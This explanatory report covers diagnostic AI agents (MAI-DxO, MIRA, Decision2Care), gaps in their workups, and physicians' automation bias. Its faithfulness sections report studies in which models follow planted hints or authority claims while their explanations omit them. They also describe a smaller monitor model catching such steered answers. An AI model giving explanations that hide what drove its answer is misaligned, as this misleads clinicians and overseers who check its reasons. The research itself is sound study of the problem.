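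The Challenger role exists for cases like this one. When the researchers reviewed some of the cases, they found that GPT-5 and an older OpenAI model, o3, sometimes stuck to an early idea after the evidence had turned against it. The panel protects better against this mistake than against missing knowledge, because all five doctors rely on the same model. If that model has never learned that a bypass can lead to vitamin deficiency, the Challenger will lack that knowledge too.

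The table gives results for 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The costs are the benchmark's estimates.

| Who ran the workup | Correct diagnosis | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | $8,409 |
| MAI-DxO with GPT-5 | 83.2% | $5,430 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 80.9% | $2,241 |
| Doctors with references | about 36% | $4,725 |

Most of the lead over doctors comes from the underlying model. GPT-5 alone scored more than twice as high as the doctors, and the panel added 4.3 percentage points, or about 13 of 304 cases. The panel had a larger effect on spending, which it cut by about a third.

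The Express Tribune's statement that workups cost less when the orchestrator designs them than when doctors do is true only of the version with a budget, which estimates the price of tests before ordering them, tracks the total and can cancel some tests. The standard version cost about $700 more per case than the doctors. The doctors' figure also includes many workups that ended in a wrong diagnosis. Dividing the cost per case by the share of correct diagnoses gives a cost per correct diagnosis of about $13,000 for the doctors, $6,500 for the standard version and $2,800 for the version with a budget.

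The comparison put the doctors at a disadvantage. They were mostly general practitioners and general internists, and they worked alone on cases that the journal had published because they were difficult. In practice many of them would have called a specialist, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the benchmark included no specialist teams. References made a large difference, as the doctors scored 22% without textbooks or the internet. The published cases may also have been in GPT-5's training data. A second set of 325 cases is less open to both objections because it came from the restricted records of more typical emergency patients. On those cases MAI-DxO scored 80% and the doctors 47%, which is still a large gap but smaller than on the journal cases.

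The panel's discussion takes place in text, so the software can store it for a later reviewer. A stored veto would show that the system considered a test and rejected it because of its cost, which is more than most hospital charts record about a human doctor's thinking. However, the written discussion may not reflect what actually caused a choice. Nori and colleagues have published the benchmark's code, so outsiders can test other systems on it if they can get access to the cases.

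None of this work involved patients, which is typical of the field. Fan and colleagues found that most evidence on medical agents comes from simulations, old records, public benchmarks and small expert evaluations. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which emergency patients will interact with MAI-DxO while they wait. Researchers will compare its assessments with those physicians make independently. EconoTimes reports that Microsoft gave no start date.

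### MIRA: an agent inside a simulated hospital record

MAI-DxO requests tests from a gatekeeper, while MIRA (Medical Intelligence for Reasoning and Action) places its orders in a health record. Dyke Ferber, Jakob Kather and colleagues described MIRA in *Nature* in June 2026. According to TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026), the team recreated more than 500 real emergency cases in a simulated hospital information system that was not connected to any real hospital. A second AI agent played each patient and answered MIRA's questions from the documented history.

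MIRA had 11 tools and more than 85,000 possible actions. It could order laboratory tests, cultures and scans, prescribe medicines, schedule procedures and admit the patient. The doctors in the comparison worked through cases with the same tools. The cardiologist Eric Topol writes in *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine* that MIRA ran on GPT-4o and used the standard hospital codes for tests, drugs and diagnoses. The codes are useful for auditing because reviewers can count and compare coded orders, whereas they could disagree about what a chatbot recommended in a paragraph of advice.

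The simulated patient had the case file, so it could have revealed the diagnosis and made MIRA's score largely meaningless. The researchers found no such leak in 933 cases. They also tried 880 prompts designed to trick or pressure the system, and had the simulated patient act anxious, paranoid or in denial. According to Topol, the system handled these tests well, with no loss of performance.

The table compares MIRA with the board-certified physicians, using Topol's figures.

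| Measure | MIRA | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis, all conditions | 87.8% | 78.1% |
| Correct diagnosis, appendicitis | 100% | 88% |
| Correct diagnosis, pancreatitis | 95.2% | 78.6% |
| Procedures correctly ordered | 53.5% | 38.3% |
| Blood tests ordered, on the study's measure | 51% | 28% |

MIRA also placed 468 medication orders, and all but one (99.8%) were right for the patient's condition and safe given allergies, kidney function and other drugs. It admitted more patients than the physicians did, which Topol attributes to the absence of financial pressure. Another possible reason is that an unnecessary admission in a simulation doesn't take a bed from another patient.

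The physicians' 78.1% comes from only a few people. Topol attributes it to four board-certified physicians, whereas Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the journal's press notice, attributes it to a panel of six across specialities. Either way, one weak performer would lower the average considerably. For example, if three doctors scored 82% and a fourth scored 66%, the average would be 78%. Testing the same doctors on more cases would measure their performance more precisely, but it wouldn't make them more representative of the profession.

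The overall score combines eight diagnoses, and results differed widely among them. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to presentation of two new medical AI models*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield points out that MIRA's lead came mostly from conditions with clear test results, such as appendicitis and pancreatitis. Both MIRA and the doctors did worst on pneumonia and urinary tract infections, which are among the most common reasons for an emergency visit. MIRA's and the doctors' results were also closest on these two conditions.

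Xing also objects that MIRA ordered roughly twice as many blood tests as the doctors, so it may have been more accurate because it had more information. This weakens any claim that MIRA reasons better from the same facts. It is less damaging to the claim that MIRA runs a good workup, since choosing tests is part of the job and, as Topol notes, MIRA ordered substantially fewer scans. But extra blood tests also produce more false alarms. Laboratories usually set the normal range so that about 5% of healthy people fall outside it. If a healthy person has 20 unrelated tests, the chance of at least one false alarm that somebody has to follow up is about 64%.

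Julie Jacko of the University of Edinburgh points out in the same collection of comments that several of the study's main outcomes compare MIRA's choices with hospital records, so the system gets credit for reproducing what doctors did, whether or not that was the best care. An agent scores lower if it skips a needless scan that the original team ordered, but is not penalised for omitting a useful test that the team also missed. The 53.5% for procedures is therefore hard to interpret, since some of the procedures MIRA left out may have been unnecessary. Jacko adds that some of the measures favour systems that order more, which is not the same as better judgement.

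Midhun Parakkal Unni, also of Sheffield, notes that GPT-4o's training data may have included papers about the public collection of hospital records from which the cases came. MIRA is open source, so outsiders can investigate some of these doubts. A similar agent could now do better than these figures. Dominic Oliver of the University of Oxford says the researchers did the work roughly two years before publication, and Topol calls the underlying model obsolete.

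TU Dresden calls MIRA a "co-pilot", and Kather compares such agents to an aircraft's autopilot, with physicians keeping ultimate responsibility. In the experiment, however, MIRA chose and carried out each step inside the simulation, and no doctor approved an order or interrupted the workup. This is A4 behaviour on Liu and Liu's scale, although in a simulation it could not harm anyone. The results therefore suggest what the agent can do alone, but not how well a physician would catch its mistakes.

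### The test that nobody ordered

A physician who reviews a workup like MIRA's reads a file that the agent assembled. The diagnosis will usually fit the results in the file, because the agent chose the diagnosis to fit them, but the file won't show what the agent never asked about.

An agent assessing the woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen might record her symptoms, her tenderness and a raised white cell count, then report a 70% chance of appendicitis. If 70 of every 100 women with these findings have appendicitis, 5 have a pregnancy outside the womb and 25 have something else, that estimate is perfectly calibrated. The agent's reasons are medically sound, and every number in the file is correct. But it did not order a pregnancy test, which would have detected nearly all of the five pregnancies, any of which could be fatal to the woman if missed. A calibration check would not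 reveal this omission because it does not test whether the agent should have collected more evidence.

GPT-5's failed workup of the patient with scurvy illustrates the same problem. A reviewer would have found a long list of investigations into the nervous system, and its length might have been reassuring. To notice the gap, the reviewer would have had to think of vitamin C with little help from the file.

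Better logging helps only a little with omissions. MIRA had more than 85,000 possible actions, so a workup that uses 50 leaves nearly all of them undone. Almost none of those omissions matter, so a list of them would be useless. A log of tests that the agent considered and rejected, such as those MAI-DxO vetoed because of cost, is more manageable, but it misses the worst case, in which the agent never considered a needed test.

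Hospitals can catch some omissions with a fixed rule. For example, software could hold any abdominal CT order for a woman of childbearing age until her record contains a pregnancy test. Such rules work for omissions that people have learned to expect, but they would miss an unmeasured vitamin C level in a patient who falls, because no hospital would require that test for every such patient.

For the rest, somebody has to assess the patient without starting from the agent's file. A reviewing doctor could read only the initial complaint, list the tests they would want, and then compare that list with the agent's workup, much as the doctor-first group did in Everett and colleagues' trial. This takes time, so a busy hospital might do it for only a sample of patients. That would help the hospital estimate how often the agent misses things, but it would not catch errors in the other patients' workups.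 The planned Boston study, in which physicians make their own assessments alongside MAI-DxO's, could show how often the two differ.

Omissions are also easier to study in a simulation than in a hospital. In SDBench, the whole case exists before the agent starts, so a researcher can look up what a skipped test would have shown if the original doctors ran it. In a hospital, if a patient gets worse a week after the agent skipped a test, an investigator can confirm the omission but can only guess what the test would have shown at the time.

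The interview has the same weakness, and it may be worse there. Oliver points out that real patients may not realise that an experience is a symptom, or may struggle to describe it. The simulated patients answered from notes in which a clinician had already drawn out the relevant facts. MIRA and MAI-DxO also worked from text alone, and a physician who reads the transcript has no more information than they had.

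### Fourteen steps at 98%

Long workups give an agent more chances to go wrong. Suppose a workup has 14 steps: eight questions, two examinations, three tests and a diagnosis. Suppose also that each step is right 98% of the time, that a mistake in one has no effect on the chance of a mistake in another, and that a single mistake spoils the result. The chance of a sound workup is then

0.98 × 0.98 × … (14 times) = 0.98¹⁴ ≈ 0.75

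If a workup has 14 steps and an agent gets each one right 98% of the time, with errors independent of each other, about one workup in four will contain an error. The chance of an error-free workup is 87% at 99% accuracy per step and 49% at 95%. A hospital that approved an agent because each component scored 98% in testing could be badly surprised by how often whole workups fail.

The calculation makes two assumptions that don't hold in real workups. The first is that mistakes are independent. They tend to cluster, because a wrong early idea leads to a series of poor choices, as happened to GPT-5 with the scurvy patient. If each step is still right 98% of the time, clustering means that mistakes spoil fewer workups. If every mistake fell in the same 2% of patients, the other 98% of workups would be clean, whereas if no two mistakes fell in the same workup, only 72% would be. But a workup with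 clustered mistakes goes wrong throughout, and because its steps agree with one another, a reviewer has fewer contradictions to notice.

The second assumption, that a single mistake spoils the result, is more misleading than the first because a workup can recover from mistakes. If an agent forgets to ask where the pain started, the omission no longer matters once a scan shows an inflamed appendix. If it favours a kidney stone and the scan shows none, a competent agent reconsiders the other possible diagnoses. Suppose later steps catch and repair half of all mistakes. Each step then leaves an uncorrected mistake 1% of the time instead of 2%, and the chance of a sound workup rises from 75% to 87%. If they repair four fifths, it rises to about 95%. MAI-DxO's Challenger is meant to raise this repair rate, as is its panel's review of the diagnosis after every round of results. An agent may also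 recover in one run and fail in the next. Repeated runs, such as those of the later MIRA-v2, can help measure this variation.

Recovering from a mistake requires evidence that conflicts with it. This may be part of why MIRA did so well on appendicitis and pancreatitis, where a scan or a blood test can overturn a wrong idea, and less well on pneumonia and urinary infections, where the results are often less clear. Omissions are so persistent because a test that nobody ordered produces no result to make the agent or a doctor think again, whereas the result of an ill-chosen test may fit badly enough to do so.

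Some steps cannot be undone even when the agent corrects itself. If it sends a woman for a CT scan before ordering a pregnancy test, a positive test will correct the diagnosis, but the fetus will already have been exposed to radiation.

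## Can a clinician check the model's reasons?

The doctor who has to sign an agent's CT order for the woman with abdominal pain can first read the agent's reasons: her pain has moved to the lower right, her white cell count is raised, and a guideline recommends imaging. Comparing these reasons with her chart takes a minute or two, and American rules on decision support treat this step as important.

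Reading the model's reasons protects the patient only if the reasons are faithful, meaning they reflect what actually produced the order, and the doctor notices when they are wrong. Researchers have mostly studied these two conditions separately. Computer scientists alter exam questions and watch what happens to a model's explanation, while medical researchers give doctors bad advice and watch what the doctors do.

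### Changing the input to test the explanation

Researchers can't read a model's reasons from its billions of weights, so they test its explanations using its inputs and outputs. They ask the model a question and record its answer and explanation, then change one detail in the input and ask again. If the answer changes by more than the model's random variation, that detail influenced it, and a faithful explanation should mention the detail.

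Miles Turpin and colleagues established this approach in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one test, they arranged a prompt's worked examples so that the right option was always A. The models became more likely to choose A on a new question, and their explanations defended A on its merits without mentioning the pattern. A failure like this shows that an explanation left something out, but a pass shows much less because the test covers only the one influence that the researchers thought to plant.

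In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) applied the method to questions from medical licensing exams. They compared how much each fact about a patient affected a model's answer with how much the model's explanations implied it did. GPT-3.5 had a moderate faithfulness score of 0.50, with wide uncertainty (0.18 to 0.77), and the other models scored lower. In one question, the patient's mental status on arrival had one of the largest effects on a model's answer, but its explanations rarely mentioned it.

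Commercial models from 2025 were still easy to steer. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) added a line to each of 100 exam questions saying that a wrong option was correct.

| Model | Correct with no hint | Chose the wrong option in the hint | Explanation mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 74% | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86% | 80% | About half the time |
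| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 85% | Almost never |

A model that follows the hint may just be treating it as an instruction, which Afolabi and colleagues concede is unsurprising in models trained to follow instructions. The model's failure to mention the hint is more worrying, because a reader of its explanation would think the patient's symptoms had determined the answer. Claude was more open about the hint but no harder to mislead.

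Doctors can give the model a hint like this without meaning to, as doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial did when they pasted in their own diagnoses along with the case. If the model's explanation then cites only the symptoms, its answer looks like independent support for the doctor's diagnosis.

Afolabi and colleagues also had each model quote the part of the question behind each step of its reasoning. They then blacked out one quoted passage at a time and asked the question again, and the answer changed for only about 10% of the steps. The models may still have relied on the quoted passages, since a good doctor who saw five signs of appendicitis would also keep the diagnosis if one were removed. Blacking out passages corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it made right answers wrong. For ChatGPT, the correction rate is based on only the eight questions it had originally got wrong.

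In a larger audit, *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' written reasoning reflected changes in the clinical facts. They made small edits to exam questions, such as changing "mild" to "severe" or "reports fever" to "does not report fever". One question asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. When the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic", Meta's Llama 3.1 8B still reasoned about the acute form and gave the same drug. Across 11 models with readable reasoning, the reasoning did not reflect the edit and the answer stayed the same in 72.9% of cases.

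Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so an unchanged answer was usually not a mistake. A model could also have processed the new fact without restating it. Xu and colleagues therefore deleted, altered or reordered steps in the reasoning itself before letting the model continue. Accuracy hardly changed, even for GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, which suggests that the answer didn't depend much on the written steps. Most of the 14 models in the audit were small and well behind today's best, so the 72.9% may not apply to current systems.

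Xu and colleagues call such reasoning "decorative", meaning that it does not drive the answer. This is a weaker claim than saying that it misdescribes what drove the answer. Decorative reasoning can still be useful to a doctor as an argument. If the woman's white cell count is raised and the guideline does recommend a scan, the doctor has grounds to sign the order whatever happened inside the model. But treating the explanation as information about the model can cause problems. A reviewer investigating a missed diagnosis, for example, may fix something that had no effect on it.

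A correct answer doesn't show that the model's explanation is faithful. On 150 exam questions, *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) found that explanations for correct answers were often less faithful than explanations for incorrect ones. One possible cause is that a model was trained on so many similar questions that it can answer without using the findings it cites. The study also found that models could give the same answer with different reasoning, so a clinician can't check the reasons by asking several times and getting the same diagnosis.

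### The working that the doctor doesn't see

Many recent models write a long working text, the *reasoning trace*, before they compose the answer that the user reads. Early results suggested that the trace is a poor place to look for the model's real reasons. *Lie to Me* (2026) recounts a 2025 experiment that planted six types of hint in general-knowledge questions for two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The share of influential hints that the traces mentioned was often below 20%.

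A September 2026 study of medical questions found a different result. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) compared two ways to mislead a model on 8,627 questions. One was a made-up clinical claim that favoured a wrong option, and the other was a bare assertion that the wrong option was correct. The assertion misled all three models more often. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 21% of the time after the made-up claim and 49% after the assertion.

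The effect also depended on who was said to have made the assertion. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 71 percentage points more often when the assertion was attributed to an authority, but only 4 points more often when it was attributed to the patient. Scepticism about a patient's self-diagnosis may be reasonable, but hospital records contain many statements that carry some authority. Linzmayer and Elhadad point out that staff can copy a diagnostic error from one progress note to the next until it reads as confirmed history.

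They then checked 1,153 of the questions to see where the misleading statement turned up. The two open models, whose traces anyone can read, mentioned it in 81–98% of traces. GPT-5.4's visible answers, by contrast, left it out 52% of the time when it was made-up evidence and 87% of the time when it was a bare assertion. Of the answers that left out the assertion, 61% had still adopted the wrong option, compared with only 2% of those that left out the evidence. A doctor who sees no mention of an outside influence therefore can't conclude much without knowing what sort of influence to expect.

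Linzmayer and Elhadad also had a smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, read the outputs and flag answers steered by something other than the clinical evidence. With guidance on what to look for, it caught 78% of the steered answers from the larger open model's reasoning traces, while falsely flagging 5% of clean ones. It never caught more than 32% from the visible answers alone. The 78% is probably optimistic, since they wrote the guidance after studying the same data, but the gap is large. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all withhold the full traces of their leading models, so a hospital that builds an agent on one of these models gets only the less informative text.

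Even a full trace can be shaped by something that appears nowhere in it. Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 traces in which a small model had adopted the wrong answer without referring to the planted statement. They cut each trace at various points, attached the first part to a copy of the question without the planted statement, and had the model finish it 30 times. If the model kept giving the wrong answer, the partial reasoning must already have favoured it. The chance of the wrong answer reached 50% about a third of the way through the trace when the planted statement was made-up evidence, and about 70% of the way through when it was a bare assertion. Nobody has shown the same pattern in a larger model.

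For the woman with abdominal pain, the planted statement might be a triage note that reads "probable kidney stone". If the agent then recommends treatment for a stone and cites her pain and vomiting as the reasons, the doctor can't tell from those reasons whether the note determined the recommendation. The direct way to check is to delete the note and run the case again, which Decision2Care makes practical to do routinely.

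### Planting errors in the advice

Faithfulness matters less if doctors catch bad advice anyway. The clearest way to test whether they do is to put errors into the advice deliberately, so that researchers know which recommendations a careful doctor should reject.

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, did this with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes, using ordinary references and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The recommendations were unaltered for a random half of the physicians and contained deliberate errors in three of the six vignettes for the other half. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted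 ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Three physicians graded the answers without knowing who had received which advice. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participating physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. If these averages cover all six vignettes, and the three sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases where they occurred.

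So the course did not stop physicians from accepting bad recommendations that they were free to ignore. The trial can't show whether it helped somewhat, because every participant had taken it. There was also no group working without AI. Some of the 14 points may come from automation bias, where physicians who would have got a case right alone followed the AI's bad advice, but some may come from physicians who would have got it wrong anyway and didn't receive the correct advice that the other group did.

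That distinction is less of a problem in one imaging experiment because the effect was so large. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested score on the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

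| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists working alone would be unlikely to score only one mammogram in five correctly, so the wrong suggestions probably caused most of this drop. Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. The setting was artificial. A product that was wrong on 30% of mammograms would soon lose its users' trust, but the experiment ended before that could happen.

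Showing clinicians more of the model's reasoning may not help. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

The harm from an AI tool's errors can be small when the tool is usually right. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists made 5,264 readings with AI assistance. In 477 readings (9.1%), the diagnosis was wrong without the AI and right with it. Accuracy got worse in 32 (0.6%), and 12 of those met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting the AI's error.

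These results are compatible with the planted-error experiments because the two measure different quantities. Planted errors measure how often doctors accept a tool's mistakes. The number of patients harmed also depends on how often the tool is wrong where the doctor would have been right. If a tool makes such an error in 2% of cases and the doctor accepts half of those errors, one patient in a hundred gets a wrong diagnosis because of the tool. A more accurate tool makes errors rarer, but it may also make doctors more likely to accept the ones that remain, since they seldom see a reason to check.

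Doctors can also trust AI too little. Medical Economics describes "algorithm aversion", a tendency to override algorithmic advice even after being told it is more accurate. About 75% of studies have found it, and it is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. Penda's clinicians often ignored alerts that a panel later judged sound. Warning them to be more sceptical of AI would have made that problem worse, so training has to help doctors tell good advice from bad.

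### When the reasons come with references

References should help a doctor check the model's reasons, because the doctor can look them up. DeepRare, a rare-disease diagnosis system published in *Nature* in 2026, links its reasoning to medical sources. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) object in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* that naming a source does not show how each of a patient's findings affected the decision.

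A 19-year-old has a tremor and abnormal liver tests. A system suggests Wilson's disease, in which copper builds up in the body, and cites a review that lists a low level of the blood protein ceruloplasmin as a typical sign. The doctor can confirm that the review exists, that it says this and that the patient's level is low. Yet the system might have suggested Wilson's disease even if the level had been normal, perhaps because a referral letter had already raised the possibility. The review supports the general medical claim, but no medical article can show whether this patient's low level influenced the system's suggestion.

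In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested whether references help doctors tell right answers from wrong ones. Their system, CORA, searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and answers with links to the passages it used. For the experiment, it ran on Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which a hospital could host on its own computers. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions. After answering each question alone, they saw CORA's answer and the passages, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed their own.

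Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and helpful changes outnumbered harmful ones by nearly five to one. When most of the physicians who rated a question thought that at least one passage supported CORA's answer, the answer was correct 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% when they found no support. Physicians therefore had good reason to give weight to a supporting passage.

The same habit failed when CORA was wrong. In 48 decisions, the physician started with the right answer and CORA disagreed. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they saw no support for CORA in the passages, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought a passage supported it. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing the evidence that settles the question, and that the physicians did not reliably notice when that evidence was missing.

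Twenty-three decisions is a very small sample. The researchers also didn't control which passages looked supportive, and the physicians rated them after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who was already wavering might have been readier to find support in a passage. An experiment that randomly paired wrong answers with relevant, irrelevant or missing references could settle this. The researchers could identify the 48 cases only because each physician had answered before seeing CORA's advice.

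### Trust in an agent that shows its work

Besides references, an agent can show its tool use. When it runs a search or a dosage calculator, the software can display the request and the result, which, unlike a written rationale, are a record of what actually happened. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 24-year-old woman with a racing heart and poorly controlled asthma. Without tools, the model recommended adenosine, the standard first drug. With tools, it searched the guidelines for adenosine's safety in asthma, found a warning that the drug can narrow the airways, and recommended verapamil instead. A physician can check the asthma in the chart and the warning in the guideline.

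Yan and colleagues gave 315 difficult cases with images to OpenAI's o3 with tools, o3 without tools, and GPT-4o. Three physicians compared the reasoning of the two o3 versions without knowing which was which, then ranked all three final answers by how willing they would be to adopt them. They preferred the reasoning of o3 with tools in 84% of cases. The most common reason, in 119 of those 265 cases, was that the model had cited literature or guidelines.

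The version with tools was correct in only 34.9% of cases, and physicians still ranked 23.9% of its wrong answers first, which Yan and colleagues call over-reliance. However, the physicians had to put one of the three answers first in every case, even if all three were wrong. Ranking at random would have put about a third of that version's wrong answers first. The 23.9% is therefore not an estimate of how often a physician would act on a wrong answer.

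The physicians ranked the version with tools first in 154 cases. The published counts imply that about 105 of those answers were correct, out of roughly 110 correct answers in all, and 49 were wrong, out of about 205 wrong answers. Trust followed correctness quite closely, but nearly a third of the answers ranked first were wrong because the model was wrong so often. The version without tools had a slightly higher share of its wrong answers ranked first (27.4%), so visible tool use doesn't seem to have made errors more persuasive in this comparison. That conclusion is tentative because only three physicians took part.

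The physicians also caught some faults by reading the steps. In the 50 cases where they did not prefer the reasoning with tools, they most often objected to repeated searches that found nothing useful (21 cases) or to evidence that the model had found but misapplied (15). This kind of check may be getting harder, because newer models do not show users the details of their tool use. Yan and colleagues used o3, already an old model, for that reason.

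### If the doctor's own skill fades

Catching a bad recommendation takes medical knowledge. The very experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. If regular use of AI erodes that knowledge, oversight could weaken over the years even if the software and the rules stay the same.

Medical Economics reports that researchers have documented a loss of skill among endoscopists who work with AI-assisted colonoscopy, in which software marks possible growths on the video. A 2025 study in Poland compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after their centres introduced it. This is the right comparison because it shows what the doctors can do without the software.

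However, the study was observational, so other changes over the same months could have affected the result. If doctors began using AI for the patients most likely to have growths, for example, the patients left for ordinary colonoscopy would have fewer growths to find, and the doctors would seem to have got worse. A heavier workload or a change of staff could have a similar effect. A before-and-after comparison also can't distinguish a lasting loss of skill from a lapse of attention in doctors used to the software's prompts, and the two would need different remedies.

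Spotting a growth on a screen is also a different skill from noticing that nobody ordered a pregnancy test. Doctors may lose one faster than the other, and we can't tell which from the colonoscopy result. A hospital could learn more by having its doctors work up a random sample of cases without AI every few months and tracking how well they do, which would also give them practice.

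## Decision2Care: a workup recorded as probabilities that can be re-run

Hospitals investigate missed diagnoses at *morbidity and mortality conferences*, where clinicians review a case that went wrong and ask what the team knew at each step and why it did or did not order a particular test. The doctors involved can answer from memory and from the chart. An agent built on a language model can also give reasons, but these may leave out what actually caused the decision.

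In November 2026, Bao and colleagues proposed a different kind of record for such reviews. Their agent, Decision2Care, works up emergency patients and makes each decision by assigning a probability to every option in a list. It saves the whole list but doesn't write any reasons.

### Typed questions and fixed rules

Decision2Care has two main parts, a *decision model* and a *controller*. The decision model uses the patient's data so far to answer two types of question. For a multiple-choice question, it gives the options probabilities that add up to 1. For a yes/no question, it gives one probability, for example that the hospital should run a certain blood test now. The controller is ordinary software that turns these answers into actions by fixed rules. It carries out the most likely action in a multiple-choice question and treats 0.5 or above on a yes/no question as a yes.

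For the woman with abdominal pain, one round might go like this:

1. The model spreads its probability over the available actions: examine her, check her vital signs, order laboratory tests, order a scan, review her home medicines or give a final diagnosis. Laboratory tests come out likeliest, so the controller picks them.
2. The model ranks the groups of laboratory tests and then answers a yes/no question about each test in a group. The controller orders every test that reaches 0.5.
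3. The software looks up the results and adds them to her data.
4. The next round starts from the updated data.

The rounds normally end when "final diagnosis" is the most likely action. The controller then works down ICD-10-CM, the standard US list of diagnosis codes, from broad chapters to single codes. It multiplies the probabilities along each path and keeps several paths open, so one doubtful choice near the top doesn't determine the diagnosis. A whole workup takes 233 questions on average.

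For each question, the log holds the patient's data at that moment, the probabilities and the rule the controller applied. Suppose the model gives a pregnancy test a probability of 0.44. The controller doesn't order the test, but a reviewer can see that the probability was just below the threshold. The reviewer can also ask the model the same question again, using the logged data.

A good conventional log provides some of what Decision2Care does. *ClinGuard* (2026), a governance framework for coordinating care, gives an example record for a patient moving to a nursing facility. The record covers the evidence, policies, alternatives, verdict, action and times, and includes a digital fingerprint that would reveal any later change to the patient data. Decision2Care also scores every alternative and allows the workup to be re-run.

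The same method covers drug orders. One patient with appendicitis had a listed allergy to the antibiotic cefaclor. Decision2Care first chose metronidazole with ceftriaxone, and its allergy check flagged ceftriaxone. The check flagged cefazolin on the next attempt, and the system then chose metronidazole with ciprofloxacin. A pharmacist reading the log could follow all three choices and both flags.

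### From 0.05 to 0.96

One patient in the study had pain in the upper right abdomen shortly after surgery to remove the gallbladder. The cause was a *pulmonary embolism*, a blood clot in the lungs, which doctors often miss. Given only the patient's history, the model assigned a probability of 0.89 to cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) and 0.05 to pulmonary embolism. The history listed cholecystitis as the reason for the operation, but the patient no longer had a gallbladder. The probability of pulmonary embolism rose to 0.45 after a CT scan of the abdomen and to 0.96 after a CT scan of the chest. Decision2Care reached the right diagnosis in all five runs of this case.

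A morbidity and mortality conference could use that sequence because it shows which early idea was wrong and which scan corrected it. In the odds form of Bayes' theorem, the rise from 0.45 to 0.96 means the chest CT multiplied the odds of an embolism by about 29. But Decision2Care did not derive that factor from frequencies a reviewer could check. The model read the report and returned 0.96, and the log contains no reason for that value rather than, say, 0.80.

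Bao and colleagues obtained the sequence of differentials after the workup, by rebuilding the patient's data at each point and asking the model for a differential, so the sequence played no part in the workup itself. The controller ordered the chest CT because it had the highest probability on the imaging menu. The same model produced the differentials and the imaging probabilities from the same data, so a suspicion of embolism may well have raised the probability for the chest CT, but the log doesn't establish that. A reviewer could test this by removing the findings that pointed to an embolism and checking whether the probability for the scan fell.

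Bao and colleagues chose this case from those in which the wrong disease initially ranked first, partly because its probabilities changed so much, so it isn't representative. Across all patients, the true disease ranked first in the differential 71% of the time on the history alone and 93% of the time after the workup. In an average run, the results corrected the leading diagnosis in about 124 patients and replaced a correct one with a wrong one in 4.

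### Speed and accuracy beside MIRA-v2

The study compared Decision2Care with MIRA-v2, a text-based agent that, like the original MIRA, interviews a simulated patient and requests tests. Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues had adapted the original so that a hospital could run it on its own computers (*On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, 2026).

Both systems worked up 546 emergency admissions from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, covering 12 diseases. Bao and colleagues ran each system five times per patient and tried MIRA-v2 with three language models.

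| System | Correct diagnosis | Median time per workup | Cost per workup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision2Care | 86.5% | 2.2 seconds | $0.002 |
| MIRA-v2 with GPT-OSS-120B | 86.1% | 92.7 seconds | $0.038 |
| MIRA-v2 with GLM-5 | 89.9% | 92.4 seconds | $0.127 |
| MIRA-v2 with Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.7% | 100.1 seconds | $0.146 |

Decision2Care was as accurate as the least accurate version of MIRA-v2 and significantly less accurate than the other two. It correctly diagnosed about 28 fewer of the 546 patients than the Claude version did. More than half of that difference came from cholecystitis, which Decision2Care often coded as gallstones without inflammation. Appendicitis and cholecystitis made up half of the admissions, so they strongly affect the averages. Decision2Care correctly diagnosed nearly every patient with appendicitis but fewer than half of the 21 with pneumonia.

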